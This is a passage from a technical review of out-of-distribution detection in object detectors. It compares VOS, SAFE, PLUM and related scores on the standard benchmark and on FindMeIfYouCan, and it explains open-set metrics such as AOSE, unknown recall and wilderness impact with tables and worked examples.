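| ID validation images | 4,952 | 10,000 |
| OOD images from MS-COCO | 930 | 1,880 |
| OOD images from OpenImages | 1,761 | 1,761 |
| Confidence threshold in the 2026 rerun | 0.573 | 0.401 |

The last row comes from Lee and colleagues, who reran much of the benchmark in 2026. The threshold is the one that gives the best F1 on the ID validation images.

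The benchmark counts any accepted box on an OOD image as an error, wherever the box lies. This is reasonable if the image really contains no known object, because every known label in it is then wrong. But it means the benchmark measures how well a detector rejects wrong labels, which is not quite the same as how well it recognizes unknown objects.

Conversely, the benchmark counts all detections on ID images as known. If a PASCAL-VOC photograph contains an unknown object and the detector labels it a horse, a method that flags the box loses points.

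Retraining adds a further complication because it changes the boxes a detector produces. Du and colleagues report that the VOS detector trained on BDD100K finds about 25% more boxes on OOD data than the ordinary detector at the same settings. For every 100 boxes from the ordinary detector on the MS-COCO images, the energy score wrongly accepts about 60. If the 25% increase holds for these images, VOS would produce 125 boxes and wrongly accept 44% of them, or about 55. The error rate falls by about a quarter, but the number of wrongly accepted boxes would fall by only about 8%. The extra boxes may still be useful if they lie on unknown objects that the ordinary detector would have ignored.

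### Results with ID-only training

Du and colleagues compared VOS with eight methods that use no real outliers, all on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. Five work on an already trained detector. One of these, Gram matrices, compares the correlations between feature channels with those seen in training. The other three retrain the detector. Generalized ODIN replaces the classification layer, CSI adds a task with rotated images, and GAN synthesis trains on generated images.

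| Method | Retrains the detector | VOC / COCO FPR95 | VOC / COCO AUROC | VOC / OpenImages FPR95 | BDD / COCO FPR95 | BDD / COCO AUROC | BDD / OpenImages FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | No | 70.99 | 83.45 | 73.13 | 80.94 | 75.87 | 79.04 |
| ODIN | No | 59.82 | 82.20 | 63.14 | 62.85 | 74.44 | 58.92 |
| Mahalanobis | No | 96.46 | 59.25 | 96.27 | 57.66 | 84.92 | 60.16 |
| Energy | No | 56.89 | 83.69 | 58.69 | 60.06 | 77.48 | 54.97 |
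| Gram matrices | No | 62.75 | 79.88 | 67.42 | 60.93 | 74.93 | 77.55 |
| Generalized ODIN | Yes | 59.57 | 83.12 | 70.28 | 57.27 | 85.22 | 50.17 |
| CSI | Yes | 59.91 | 81.83 | 57.41 | 47.10 | 84.09 | 37.06 |
| GAN synthesis | Yes | 60.93 | 83.67 | 59.97 | 57.03 | 78.82 | 50.61 |
| VOS | Yes | 47.53 | 88.70 | 51.33 | 44.27 | 86.87 | 35.54 |

VOS has the lowest FPR95 in every pairing, with no loss of accuracy on the known classes. Its lead is clearest on PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO, where its FPR95 is 9.4 percentage points lower than energy's. On BDD100K, it is only 1.5 to 2.8 points ahead of CSI, and its results vary by about 2 points between training runs. Even the best result on PASCAL-VOC accepts almost half of the unknown boxes as known.

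The Mahalanobis score's performance varies most. On PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO, its FPR95 of 96.46% is slightly worse than the 95% of a random score, while on BDD100K its FPR95 is 57.66% and its AUROC is well above that of the energy score. Much of this variation comes from which layer supplies the features. VOS works on PASCAL-VOC even though its Gaussian model fails there as a score, because VOS uses the Gaussians only to choose training examples. The success of pure noise suggests that these examples don't have to be very accurate.

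Scores that need no retraining can come close to VOS. In the 2026 rerun by Lee and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour score had an FPR95 of 42.5% on BDD100K with MS-COCO, compared with 45.9% for VOS. On PASCAL-VOC, VOS was clearly better, with 46.4% against 60.3%.

### Why ODIN runs without its input perturbation

The "ODIN" in this table leaves out half of the original method, the input perturbation. The original computes the gradient of a classifier's confidence with respect to every pixel, shifts the image slightly in the direction that raises the confidence, and runs the classifier again. This tends to raise the confidence more for ID images than for OOD images. The Mahalanobis score originally included a similar step.

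Du and colleagues set the size of the shift to zero for both methods. They state that ROIAlign, the operation a detector uses to crop and resample regions of its feature map, prevents gradients from passing through the whole network. Without the shift, ODIN is just a softmax with a temperature of 1,000. The pixel version by Angus and colleagues had also left out the shift, but for a different reason.

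It seems possible to get around the technical obstacle, since the SAFE method, described next, computes pixel gradients for the same type of detector. Selecting boxes blocks gradients, but they can still reach the pixels through the features inside an already selected box. A practical difficulty is that each object would need its own shift, and a shift that raises the confidence of one box could change the other boxes in the image. With several detections per image, this would require many extra passes through the network. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how well the complete ODIN method would do on boxes.

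### SAFE: a small network beside a frozen detector

*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) leaves the detector unchanged and trains a small separate network to classify its boxes as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. This network uses features from the detector's backbone instead of its final classification layers. SAFE is unrelated to the similarly named SAFe of Delić and colleagues, which segments unknown objects.

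SAFE uses the outputs of four layers in a ResNet-50 backbone. Each combines a residual connection, which carries a block's input past its other layers, with batch normalisation, which rescales values using the mean and variance of the training data. Residual connections help the network preserve differences between inputs. Batch normalisation can produce unusually large values on unfamiliar inputs because the stored mean and variance don't match them. Wilson and colleagues expected layers with both properties to be the best for detecting unknown objects.

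The training data contain only known objects. For each image $x$, SAFE creates a perturbed copy with the fast gradient sign method, which comes from research on adversarial attacks:

$$x_{\text{perturbed}}=x+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J\big)$$

$J$ is the detector's loss. Every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$, whichever makes the detector's predictions worse. With ResNet-50, $\epsilon$ is 8, so a pixel value of 120 becomes 128 or 112.

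SAFE then runs the detector on the clean image and records the boxes. For each box, it extracts features from the four layers in both the clean and the perturbed image, and joins each image's features into one vector. The small three-layer network learns to tell clean vectors from perturbed ones. At test time, SAFE treats a box as unknown if its features resemble those of a perturbed object. This assumes that real unknown objects affect the features similarly to adversarial noise.

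On PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages, Wilson and colleagues report an FPR95 of 17.7% for SAFE and 48.3% for VOS, both with RegNetX4.0, a stronger backbone than ResNet-50. With ResNet-50, SAFE has an FPR95 of 20.1%, which is the figure to compare with the 24.0% that Lee and colleagues obtained in 2026 from the published SAFE network. The table shows FPR95 in percent for all four pairings with ResNet-50.

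| Pairing | VOS, published | VOS, 2026 rerun | SAFE, published | SAFE, 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC / COCO | 47.5 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 51.1 |
| VOC / OpenImages | 51.3 | 54.4 | 20.1 | 24.0 |
| BDD / COCO | 44.3 | 45.9 | 32.6 | 23.9 |
| BDD / OpenImages | 35.5 | 37.0 | 16.0 | 14.0 |

The rerun confirms the overall pattern. SAFE is far better than VOS in three pairings, but not on PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO. For that pairing, SAFE's published AUROC is 80.3%, lower than the 83.7% of the ordinary energy score.

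The results partly support the choice of layers. On PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages, the four chosen layers have a lower FPR95 than all 60 convolutional layers together, which have 26.7%, while random sets of 16 other layers average 66.1%. With MS-COCO, however, using all 60 layers gives nearly the same FPR95 as using the four, and a slightly higher AUROC.

SAFE's results are so uneven that they raise the question of what its network detects. To test this, Lee and colleagues matched each detected box with a background box of the same size, placed elsewhere in the same image where it overlapped no detection. If a score depends only on objects, its AUROC for separating background boxes in ID images from those in OOD images should be about 50%. SAFE's AUROC differed from 50% by 39 points on PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages and by 43 or more in both BDD100K pairings, which are the three pairings where SAFE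 does so well. On PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO, the difference was 21 points. For VOS, it was at most 13 points in any pairing.

So SAFE can often identify which dataset an image comes from even when its input contains no object. Its training on adversarial noise may explain this. Such noise changes fine pixel patterns, and so do compression and resizing, which may differ between photo collections.

### Known and unknown objects from the same dataset

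Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023), in *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, tested directly whether the benchmark rewards detectors for recognizing which dataset an image comes from. MS-COCO's 80 classes include all 20 PASCAL-VOC classes, so they could train a detector on PASCAL-VOC and take both the known and the unknown test objects from MS-COCO, which meant that the two groups differed in class but came from the same dataset.

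| Score | Known from VOC: FPR95 | Known from VOC: AUROC | Known from COCO: FPR95 | Known from COCO: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 74.3 | 78.5 | 81.6 | 74.1 |
| Energy | 64.3 | 77.6 | 70.1 | 76.0 |
| Maximum logit | 63.9 | 77.7 | 69.6 | 76.0 |
| VOS | 49.1 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 74.4 |

All four scores get worse, but VOS worsens the most. In the usual test, its FPR95 is 15 percentage points lower than energy's. When the known objects also come from MS-COCO, its FPR95 is nearly 12 points higher than energy's and about the same as maximum softmax's. VOS also loses its lead in AUROC.

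The unknown objects come from MS-COCO in both tests, so the known objects probably explain more of the drop. VOS trains the detector to draw a tight boundary around the features of PASCAL-VOC objects. A car from MS-COCO may fall outside that boundary because it looks slightly different, which would make VOS sensitive to covariate shift. That sensitivity helps in the usual benchmark, where only the unknown objects come from a new dataset.

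Caldarella and colleagues also tried a small network trained on labelled known and unknown objects from MS-COCO. It did much better than the other scores, but its FPR95 still rose from 27.5% to 45.4% when both groups came from MS-COCO. Some of the drop in performance therefore reflects a harder task rather than a flaw specific to VOS.

Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check and got a different result for VOS. They replaced the known detections from PASCAL-VOC with known detections from MS-COCO and measured the change in AUROC. The AUROC of VOS changed by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with a 13-point drop in Caldarella and colleagues' test. The AUROC of SAFE fell by 28.4 points in Lee and colleagues' check, to near chance.

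The two tests differ in ways that could affect the results. Lee and colleagues counted only known detections that overlapped an annotated object of the predicted class, which excludes misplaced and mislabelled boxes. They also used the published VOS detector and the benchmark's own selection of OOD images. These differences don't clearly explain the 13-point gap, so it remains uncertain how much of VOS's advantage depends on the change of dataset. The evidence against SAFE is stronger, because the empty boxes and the exchanged known objects indicate the same problem.

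## FindMeIfYouCan: unknown objects that get no box

VOS, SAFE and the standard benchmark all leave out the unknown objects for which a detector produces no box. For their FindMeIfYouCan benchmark, Montoya and colleagues corrected the image selection, compared each detector's boxes with the labelled unknown objects, and found that most of those objects had no box. They took their metrics from open-set object detection, an older line of research on detectors whose test images contain unknown objects.

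### Early open-set tests

In *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017) tested whether dropout helps a detector reject unknown objects. They trained SSD, which predicts boxes and classes in a single stage, on COCO. At test time they left dropout on and ran each image through the network up to 42 times. They grouped boxes that overlapped almost completely (an IoU of at least 0.95) into "observations", averaged the class probabilities within each, and rejected observations with high entropy.

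The main test used 30,000 rendered images of indoor scenes. The scenes contain 182 kinds of object, 100 of them unknown to a network trained on COCO. Miller and colleagues introduced the absolute open-set error (AOSE), the number of observations of unknown objects that keep a known label.

| Detector | Best F1 | AOSE at best F1 | AOSE at an F1 of 0.220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SSD | 0.220 | 18,331 | 18,331 |
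| SSD with entropy test | 0.227 | 12,638 | not reported |
| Dropout, 10 runs | 0.270 | 20,991 | 8,225 |
| Dropout, 42 runs | 0.309 | 32,034 | 9,256 |

At the same F1 as ordinary SSD, dropout cuts the open-set error by about half. But setting the entropy threshold for the best F1 results in more open-set errors than with ordinary SSD, because the extra runs also produce many more boxes. With 42 runs, processing an image takes about two seconds instead of 0.05.

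AOSE in this study counts misclassified observations, not objects, and the strict grouping rule often leaves several observations on one object. In a photograph from a campus robot, for example, ordinary SSD labelled one drinks shelf "refrigerator" four times, which counts as four errors.

Dhamija and colleagues compared detector designs. Faster R-CNN has a background class, RetinaNet makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each known class, and YOLOv2 first estimates whether a region contains any known object. None of these designs reliably rejects unknown objects. In example images of elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches, Faster R-CNN reported a cow with 0.96 confidence and RetinaNet reported one with 0.77. Both were trained on only the 20 PASCAL-VOC classes.

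The background class doesn't reliably keep detectors from labeling unknown objects as known ones. Dhamija and colleagues explain that it often has a higher probability than the correct class even on known objects, so detectors ignore it and consider each known class separately when deciding whether to keep a box. YOLOv2's objectness score is supposed to be high only for known objects, but it was also high for many unknown ones.

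Ordinary tests of detectors don't reveal these problems well, because they count a box on an elephant and a box on a patch of grass as the same kind of false positive. Dhamija and colleagues therefore proposed a separate metric for errors on unknown objects, the wilderness impact.

### Metrics for a scene with ten unknown objects

Suppose the test images contain $N$ labelled unknown objects, and a box matches an object if their IoU is at least 0.5. With an OOD score in use, every unknown object has one of three outcomes:

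- found ($F$): a box matches the object, and the score flags that box as unknown
- misclassified ($M$): a box matches the object, but the score accepts its known label
- ignored ($I$): no box matches the object

Montoya and colleagues define AOSE as $M$, so they count objects where Miller and colleagues counted observations. Because $M$ grows with the size of the dataset, they also divide it by $N$ to get the normalised open-set error (nOSE). If $A$ is the number of flagged boxes that match no labelled unknown object, the nOSE, the unknown recall $R_U$ and the unknown precision $P_U$ are

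$$\mathrm{nOSE}=\frac{M}{N},\qquad R_U=\frac{F}{N},\qquad P_U=\frac{F}{F+A}$$

Wilderness impact (WI) measures how much the unknown objects reduce the precision of the known classes. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, write it as

$$\mathrm{WI}=\frac{P_K}{P_{K\cup U}}-1=\frac{\mathrm{AOSE}}{\mathrm{TP}_K+\mathrm{FP}_K}$$

$P_K$ is the precision calculated without errors on unknown objects, and $P_{K\cup U}$ is the precision with those errors included. $\mathrm{TP}_K$ and $\mathrm{FP}_K$ are the numbers of correct and wrong known-class boxes, excluding boxes on unknown objects.

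In an invented street scene with ten unknown objects, the system finds two, misclassifies three and ignores five. It also wrongly flags a shadow and a car cut off by the image border. It gives another 20 boxes known labels, and 18 of those labels are correct.

| Metric | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AOSE | 3 | 3 |
| nOSE | 3 / 10 | 30% |
| Unknown recall | 2 / 10 | 20% |
| Unknown precision | 2 / (2 + 2) | 50% |
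| Wilderness impact | 3 / 20 | 0.15 |

The other form of the wilderness impact gives the same result. Precision is 18/20 (90%) without the three errors and 18/23 (78%) with them, and 90/78 is about 1.15.

If the developer now raises the confidence threshold until all five boxes on unknown objects disappear, AOSE, nOSE and wilderness impact all fall to 0, their best possible value, even though the detector finds none of the ten unknown objects. Only the unknown recall, which also falls to 0, reflects these misses.

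Hosoya and colleagues object to AOSE and wilderness impact for this reason and because each is computed at a single operating point. Earlier studies usually computed AOSE from all boxes with a confidence of at least 0.05, and wilderness impact at the threshold where the detector finds 80% of the known objects. When Hosoya and colleagues varied the threshold, the ranking of the methods changed. They recommend average precision for unknown objects ($AP_U$), which is the area under the precision-recall curve for those objects.

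### Errors in the standard benchmark

Some of the OOD images in the standard benchmark contain known objects. Montoya and colleagues found 106 images with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables and 4 with other known classes. The tables were easy to miss because the annotators had often labelled the spoons, glasses and food but not the table. If a detector correctly reports "dining table" on such an image, the box still counts as unknown, and an OOD score is penalized for accepting it as known.

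BDD100K has fewer classes, so people were the only overlap there. Removing images with people eliminated 7 of the 1,880 COCO images and 66 of the 1,761 OpenImages images.

The images without any boxes affect the benchmark much more. The table shows the percentage of images in each OOD set for which Faster R-CNN produces no box above its confidence threshold.

| Detector | VOC / COCO | VOC / OpenImages | BDD / COCO | BDD / OpenImages |
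|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Faster R-CNN | 35.81 | 27.43 | 45.27 | 59.23 |
| Faster R-CNN trained with VOS | 32.58 | 24.08 | 40.43 | 53.72 |

With the ordinary BDD100K detector, about 1,040 of the 1,761 OpenImages photographs do not count toward AUROC or FPR95. Montoya and colleagues point out that published results for VOS, SAFE and other methods on this pair of datasets were therefore computed from about 40% of the images.

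A detector can draw a box elsewhere in the image and still miss the unknown object. FindMeIfYouCan gives an example in which the detector misses several camels and reports a car that isn't there. If an OOD score rejects the false car, AUROC counts this as fully correct, even though the system never detects the camels.

### Near, far and farther objects

For the new benchmark, Montoya and colleagues removed labelled overlaps automatically and then inspected the remaining images by hand. For detectors trained on PASCAL-VOC, they divided the unknown objects into near objects, which resemble a known class, and far objects, which do not. Near objects include zebras (which resemble horses), laptops (televisions), beds (sofas) and foxes (dogs). They also added images from the COCO and OpenImages training sets to both groups.

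The images for BDD100K form a third group, called farther. Measured with CLIP, they are less similar to the detector's training data than the near and far images are.

| Detector's training data | Group | COCO images | OpenImages images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | Near | 1,174 | 908 |
| PASCAL-VOC | Far | 938 | 1,179 |
| BDD100K | Farther | 1,873 | 1,695 |

They tested the two versions of Faster R-CNN, the smallest version of YOLOv8, and RT-DETR, a detector based on transformers. Each score got the threshold that accepts 95% of known boxes. The scores belong to four families:

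| Family | Input | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Output-based | Logits or class probabilities | Maximum softmax, energy, GEN |
| Feature-based | Features just before the logits | Nearest neighbour, Mahalanobis, DDU |
| Mixed | Both | ViM, ASH, DICE, ReAct |
| Latent-space | Features from an earlier layer | LaRD |

GEN, the generalised entropy score, is $\sum_j\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$, where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$. With three classes, it is 0.34 when the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 1.41 when they are equal. DDU fits a mixture of Gaussians to the features and measures their density. ASH, ReAct, DICE and ViM are mixed scores. ASH and ReAct modify unusually small or large feature values before computing energy. DICE removes the less important weights of the last layer, and ViM combines energy with the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training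 data.

YOLOv8 has no fully connected last layer, so no single feature vector belongs to a particular box. This rules out feature-based and mixed scores and leaves the three output-based ones. However, the paper's appendix also lists LaRD for YOLOv8. LaRD can work because it crops the predicted box's area from an earlier feature map and averages each channel, which creates a feature vector for the box.

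### How many unknown objects do detectors find?

On average, the methods identified about 14% of near unknown objects. For farther objects, the average was about 3% with output-based and mixed scores and about 9% with feature-based and latent-space scores. Each object is found, misclassified or ignored, so the share of ignored objects is 100% minus the sum of $R_U$ and nOSE. The table shows this calculation for the COCO images, using one of the better scores for each detector. All values are percentages.

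| Detector and score | Group | Found | Misclassified | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, GEN | Near | 26.1 | 14.3 | 59.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, GEN | Far | 11.0 | 8.7 | 80.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, GEN | Farther | 3.0 | 2.0 | 95.0 |
| YOLOv8, GEN | Near | 16.5 | 27.2 | 56.3 |
| YOLOv8, GEN | Far | 10.1 | 14.2 | 75.7 |
| YOLOv8, GEN | Farther | 1.7 | 3.9 | 94.4 |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis | Near | 22.8 | 0.9 | 76.3 |
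| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis | Far | 6.6 | 0.7 | 92.7 |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis | Farther | 25.0 | 0.2 | 74.8 |

The ignored share depends almost entirely on the detector. With ordinary Faster R-CNN on near objects, it stays between 55% and 60% whichever score is used, so the detector could find no more than about 45% of these objects even with a perfect score.

Comparing near and far objects is more reliable than comparing either with farther objects, because the same detector processes the near and far groups. A different detector processes the farther group. It was trained on different data, for only 10 classes, and has lower accuracy on those classes.

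RT-DETR is the exception, finding a quarter of the farther COCO objects. It also accounts for the apparent advantage of feature-based scores. Averaged over both image sources, these scores find about 20% of farther objects with RT-DETR but only about 3% with the two versions of Faster R-CNN, which is no better than the average for output-based scores.

One possible reason is that RT-DETR had trained on COCO before Montoya and colleagues adapted it to BDD100K. It had therefore learned to locate many of the objects that count as unknown here. This can't be the whole explanation, since the PASCAL-VOC version of RT-DETR had the same pretraining and puts boxes on fewer near objects than Faster R-CNN does. Either way, RT-DETR's results are weak evidence about detectors that have never seen the unknown classes.

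No score works well with every detector. The energy score finds 24.8% of the near COCO objects with Faster R-CNN, 3.0% with YOLOv8 and none with RT-DETR. The Mahalanobis score finds 0.2% with Faster R-CNN but 22.8% with RT-DETR.

### A high AUROC with few objects found

Two results for ordinary Faster R-CNN show how little AUROC and FPR95 reveal about ignored objects. ID is the positive class for both metrics.

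| Score and group (COCO images) | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) | Unknown objects found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, near | 86.5 | 45.5 | 24.8 |
| LaRD, farther | 96.6 | 15.8 | 4.2 |

LaRD scores far better on the usual metrics and flags about 86% of the unknown objects that get a box, compared with 61% for energy. But only 5% of the farther objects get a box, compared with 41% of the near ones.

Across all their results, Montoya and colleagues found moderate correlations, with absolute values between 0.56 and 0.70, between the usual metrics and most of the open-set ones. A higher AUROC therefore tends to accompany higher unknown recall but doesn't guarantee it. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 correlated with unknown precision.

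On near COCO objects, training with VOS and scoring with its energy raises AUROC from 86.5% to 90.0%. But the share of unknown objects found barely changes (24.6%, compared with 24.8% for ordinary energy), and the share misclassified rises from 16.0% to 20.5%. VOS helps somewhat with farther COCO objects, raising recall from 3.0% to 4.7%.

### Why near objects are both found and misclassified more often

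In image classification, unknown classes that resemble known ones are usually harder to detect. In FindMeIfYouCan, however, objects that resemble known classes ("near" objects) have a higher recall than those that don't ("far" objects). Montoya and colleagues suggest that this may be because object detection also requires locating the objects.

A zebra is similar in outline and texture to animals in the detector's training data, so it tends to get a high objectness score and a high probability for "horse". Its box then clears the confidence threshold, and the OOD score may flag it. A kite resembles none of the known classes, so the detector is more likely to treat it as background.

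Let $b$ be the share of unknown objects that have a box and $q$ the share of those boxes that the score flags. Then

$$R_U=b\,q,\qquad \mathrm{nOSE}=b\,(1-q)$$

For Faster R-CNN with GEN on the COCO images, $b$ is 40% for near objects and 20% for far ones, while $q$ is 65% and 56%. Both recall and nOSE are higher for near objects because twice as many of them have boxes. Among objects with boxes, GEN is slightly more likely to flag near ones than far ones. With YOLOv8, $q$ is slightly lower for near objects (38% compared with 42%).

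The confusion mostly arises before OOD scoring, in the detector, which gives a known label to every object it puts in a box. The higher nOSE therefore doesn't show that near objects are much harder for the OOD score.

### Missing labels and the confidence threshold

COCO and OpenImages don't have labels for every object. If a score flags an unlabelled lamp, the open-set metrics count a false alarm even though the lamp is unknown. Montoya and colleagues therefore keep AUROC and FPR95, which don't need object labels, alongside the new metrics.

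Missing labels affect precision more than recall. Flagging the unlabelled lamp lowers $P_U$ but doesn't change $R_U$, which covers only labelled objects. Missing labels may therefore partly explain the low precision on farther objects, about 23% for Faster R-CNN with GEN on COCO, but they can't explain the low recall. *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) tries to avoid the problem by building a test from GraspNet-1Billion, a dataset where every object is labelled.

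Hosoya and colleagues consider the problem more fundamental, because "any unknown object" doesn't specify what a detector should detect. For example, a car's wheel or wing mirror could count as a separate object or as part of the car. They propose limiting the task to unknown members of a known category, such as new species for an animal detector or foreign signs for a traffic sign detector.

This makes unknown average precision well defined. In their tests of this kind, VOS and two open-set methods did about as well as or worse than a baseline that applied an uncertainty measure to the boxes of an ordinary detector. The restriction suits an app that identifies animals, but it wouldn't cover cases such as a sofa on a motorway.

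The share of ignored objects also depends on the confidence threshold. Montoya and colleagues note that a lower threshold would leave more boxes for the OOD score to evaluate, and they suggest choosing it with unknown objects in mind. In the scene with ten unknown objects, suppose a lower threshold adds boxes on three of the five ignored objects and the score flags two of them. Recall rises from 20% to 40%, but nOSE also rises, from 30% to 40%. If the score also flags eight new boxes on shadows and hedges, precision falls from 50% to 29%. The benchmark results don't show how this tradeoff would turn out on real images.

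### Accepting or rejecting the whole image

In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) call the usual OOD tests of detectors improper and return to making one OOD decision for the whole image. They mainly argue that nobody can separate unknown objects from background unless every pixel of the training data has a label. For example, if a detector has learned to treat unlabelled moose as background, it is unclear whether a moose in a test image is an unknown object or background that the detector has correctly ignored.

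An OOD image is easier to define, as one that contains no object of a known class. Oksuz and colleagues also chose to work with whole images because they want a system that can refuse a scene and hand it to a human. In their task, Self-Aware Object Detection, a detector must first accept or reject the image. If it accepts, it must produce accurate boxes whose confidence matches their quality. It also has to cope with moderate noise, blur and fog, so it can't reject every image that looks different from the training data. It may reject a distorted image without penalty only when the distortion is among the most severe.

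The method needs no extra training. It defines each box's uncertainty as one minus its confidence, then averages the three lowest values. With Faster R-CNN trained on COCO, this gives an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 84.1% for the average over all boxes. The latter does worse because a detector can output up to 100 boxes per image, most of them low-confidence and meaningless.

To choose the threshold without OOD images, they black out the labelled objects in the validation images and use the edited images as substitutes. This threshold gave a balanced accuracy, which combines the error rates on ID and OOD images, of 87.7%, compared with 83.2% for a threshold fixed at a 95% true positive rate.

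The AUROC of 94.1% covers 110,000 OOD images from three sources, and easy images raise it considerably. More than 40% of the images are photographs of house numbers, on which the AUROC is 99.8%. On images from Objects365, a collection of everyday scenes, it is 83.7%. The lower figure is more informative because the ID test images also come from Objects365, so differences between datasets can't raise it.

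Near images are therefore harder than far ones in this test, the opposite of the recall results in FindMeIfYouCan. A detector that misses an unknown object can still pass, because an image with only low-confidence boxes has high uncertainty and the system correctly rejects it. The method also uses boxes of any confidence, so images without a confident detection stay in the evaluation. When the system accepts an image, it applies a confidence threshold to the boxes. Oksuz and colleagues choose this threshold using an error measure that penalises spurious boxes, because average precision is highest with no threshold.

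A whole-image decision works poorly when known and unknown objects appear together. Suppose a street contains three cars, with confidences of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90, and a moose that the detector labels "horse" with 0.60. The three lowest uncertainties are 0.05, 0.07 and 0.10. Their average is 0.07, the same as without the moose, so the system accepts the image. If the moose stood alone and the next two boxes had confidences of 0.10 and 0.05, the average would be 0.75, and the system would probably reject the image. The tests by Oksuz and colleagues don't measure this failure, because none of their OOD images contains a known object.

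## PLUM: what a frozen detector's features reveal

VOS retrains the whole detector, and SAFE trains a small network beside it. Lee and colleagues, who reran the standard benchmark, proposed a score that needs no training, called PLUM ("pooled, leveled, unit-norm Mahalanobis"). PLUM computes the Mahalanobis distance on earlier features than usual and compares each box only with known boxes of a similar size. ID is again the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of unknown boxes accepted as known.

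### Why one threshold fails

Lee and colleagues treat the OOD decision as a hypothesis test, with the null hypothesis that the box covers an object of a known class. The test ranks the box's score among those of known boxes and flags the box if its rank is at or below a chosen level, such as 5%. The result therefore depends on which known boxes are used for comparison.

In the paper's simulated example, known objects look much less familiar in small boxes than in large ones. A single threshold that accepts 95% of known objects overall therefore rejects 10% of those in small boxes and almost none of those in large ones. Using a separate threshold for each box size raises AUROC from 71% to 92% and lowers FPR95 from 62% to 36%.

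The same calculation works for any set of groups. Let $p_g$ and $q_h$ be the shares of known and unknown boxes in groups $g$ and $h$, and let $A_{gh}$ be the probability that a known box from group $g$ looks more familiar than an unknown box from group $h$. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{one}}=\sum_{g,h}p_g\,q_h\,A_{gh},\qquad \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{grouped}}=\sum_h q_h\,A_{hh}$$

Grouping removes the comparisons between small and large boxes. This helps if differences in size cause many of those pairs to be ranked in the wrong order, and hurts if they happen to produce the right order.

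Real detectors also show the uneven false alarms. On BDD100K, at the threshold that accepts 95% of known boxes overall, the energy score rejects 53% of the known boxes in its worst group and VOS rejects 67%. The groups are defined by box size and whether the box touches the image border.

Box size can also bias a detector's confidence. Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021), in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, prove that a detector's expected accuracy suffers if small and large boxes with the same confidence have different chances of being correct. Correcting the confidence separately for three box sizes raised one detector's accuracy on COCO from 40.1% to 40.4%. Their first attempt had lowered it to 35.7%, partly because it gave many boxes the same corrected confidence and so lost their order. The 0.3-point gain is small and concerns correct detections rather than unknown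 objects.

### From a box to a rank

PLUM takes the feature map from the last backbone stage, which has 2,048 channels in a ResNet-50. It crops the area of the candidate box, resamples it to a 7 × 7 grid and averages the grid into one vector $\phi$ of 2,048 numbers. The average discards where in the box the object lies, so a badly placed box matters less. When Lee and colleagues randomly shifted the boxes to an average IoU of 0.64 with the originals, PLUM lost at most 0.6 percentage points of AUROC. The ordinary Mahalanobis score and ViM, which use later features, lost 8 to 16 points.

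Next, PLUM scales the vector to length one, $z=\phi/\lVert\phi\rVert$. This step comes from *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), which found that in some image classifiers, feature vectors vary in length far more than the Gaussian model allows. Long vectors then tend to lie far from every class mean and short ones close to some mean, whether or not the image is familiar. A plain black image, for example, often produces weak activations and a short vector, so it can be mistaken for a known one. Scaling consistently improved the Mahalanobis score across 44 ImageNet models. The PLUM ablations don't test this step separately.

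The third step is the distance itself. PLUM runs the detector on its training images and uses the detections from half of them to compute a mean $\mu_c$ for each predicted class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$ for all classes. It doesn't use the annotations. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably, so PLUM mixes it with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

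$$\hat\Sigma=(1-\rho)\,\Sigma_0+\rho\,m\,I,\qquad s=-\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

Here $m$ is the average variance of the features, and the weight $\rho$ comes from a standard formula applied to the same detections. The raw score $s$ depends on the nearest class, regardless of the label the detector gave the box.

PLUM then sorts boxes into eight groups, from four size levels with and without border contact. The size of a box is the square root of its area in pixels, and the levels change at 112, 224 and 448. Size still affects the score within a group, so PLUM fits a line to the raw scores of known boxes in each group $g$ and subtracts it. With $a$ for the area of the box, the corrected score is

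$$S=s-\theta_g-\eta_g\log a$$

Finally, PLUM ranks $S$ among the corrected scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$ of $n$ reference boxes from the same group:

$$u=\frac{1+|\{i:r_i\le S\}|}{n+1}$$

The lines and the reference boxes come from separate quarters of the training images, neither of which supplies the class means.

An invented example with 99 reference boxes in each group shows the effect of the last two steps.

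| | Distant car | Large zebra |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −21 | −15 |
| Score the line predicts for a known box of that size | −22 | −10 |
| Corrected score | +1 | −5 |
| Reference boxes with the same or a lower score | 60 | 1 |
| Rank | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Any threshold on the raw scores that flags the zebra also flags the car, but a 5% test on the ranks flags only the zebra. In a real example from Lee and colleagues, the giraffe that the detector labelled a horse with 0.96 confidence has a rank of 0.002, while a real horse has a rank of 0.92.

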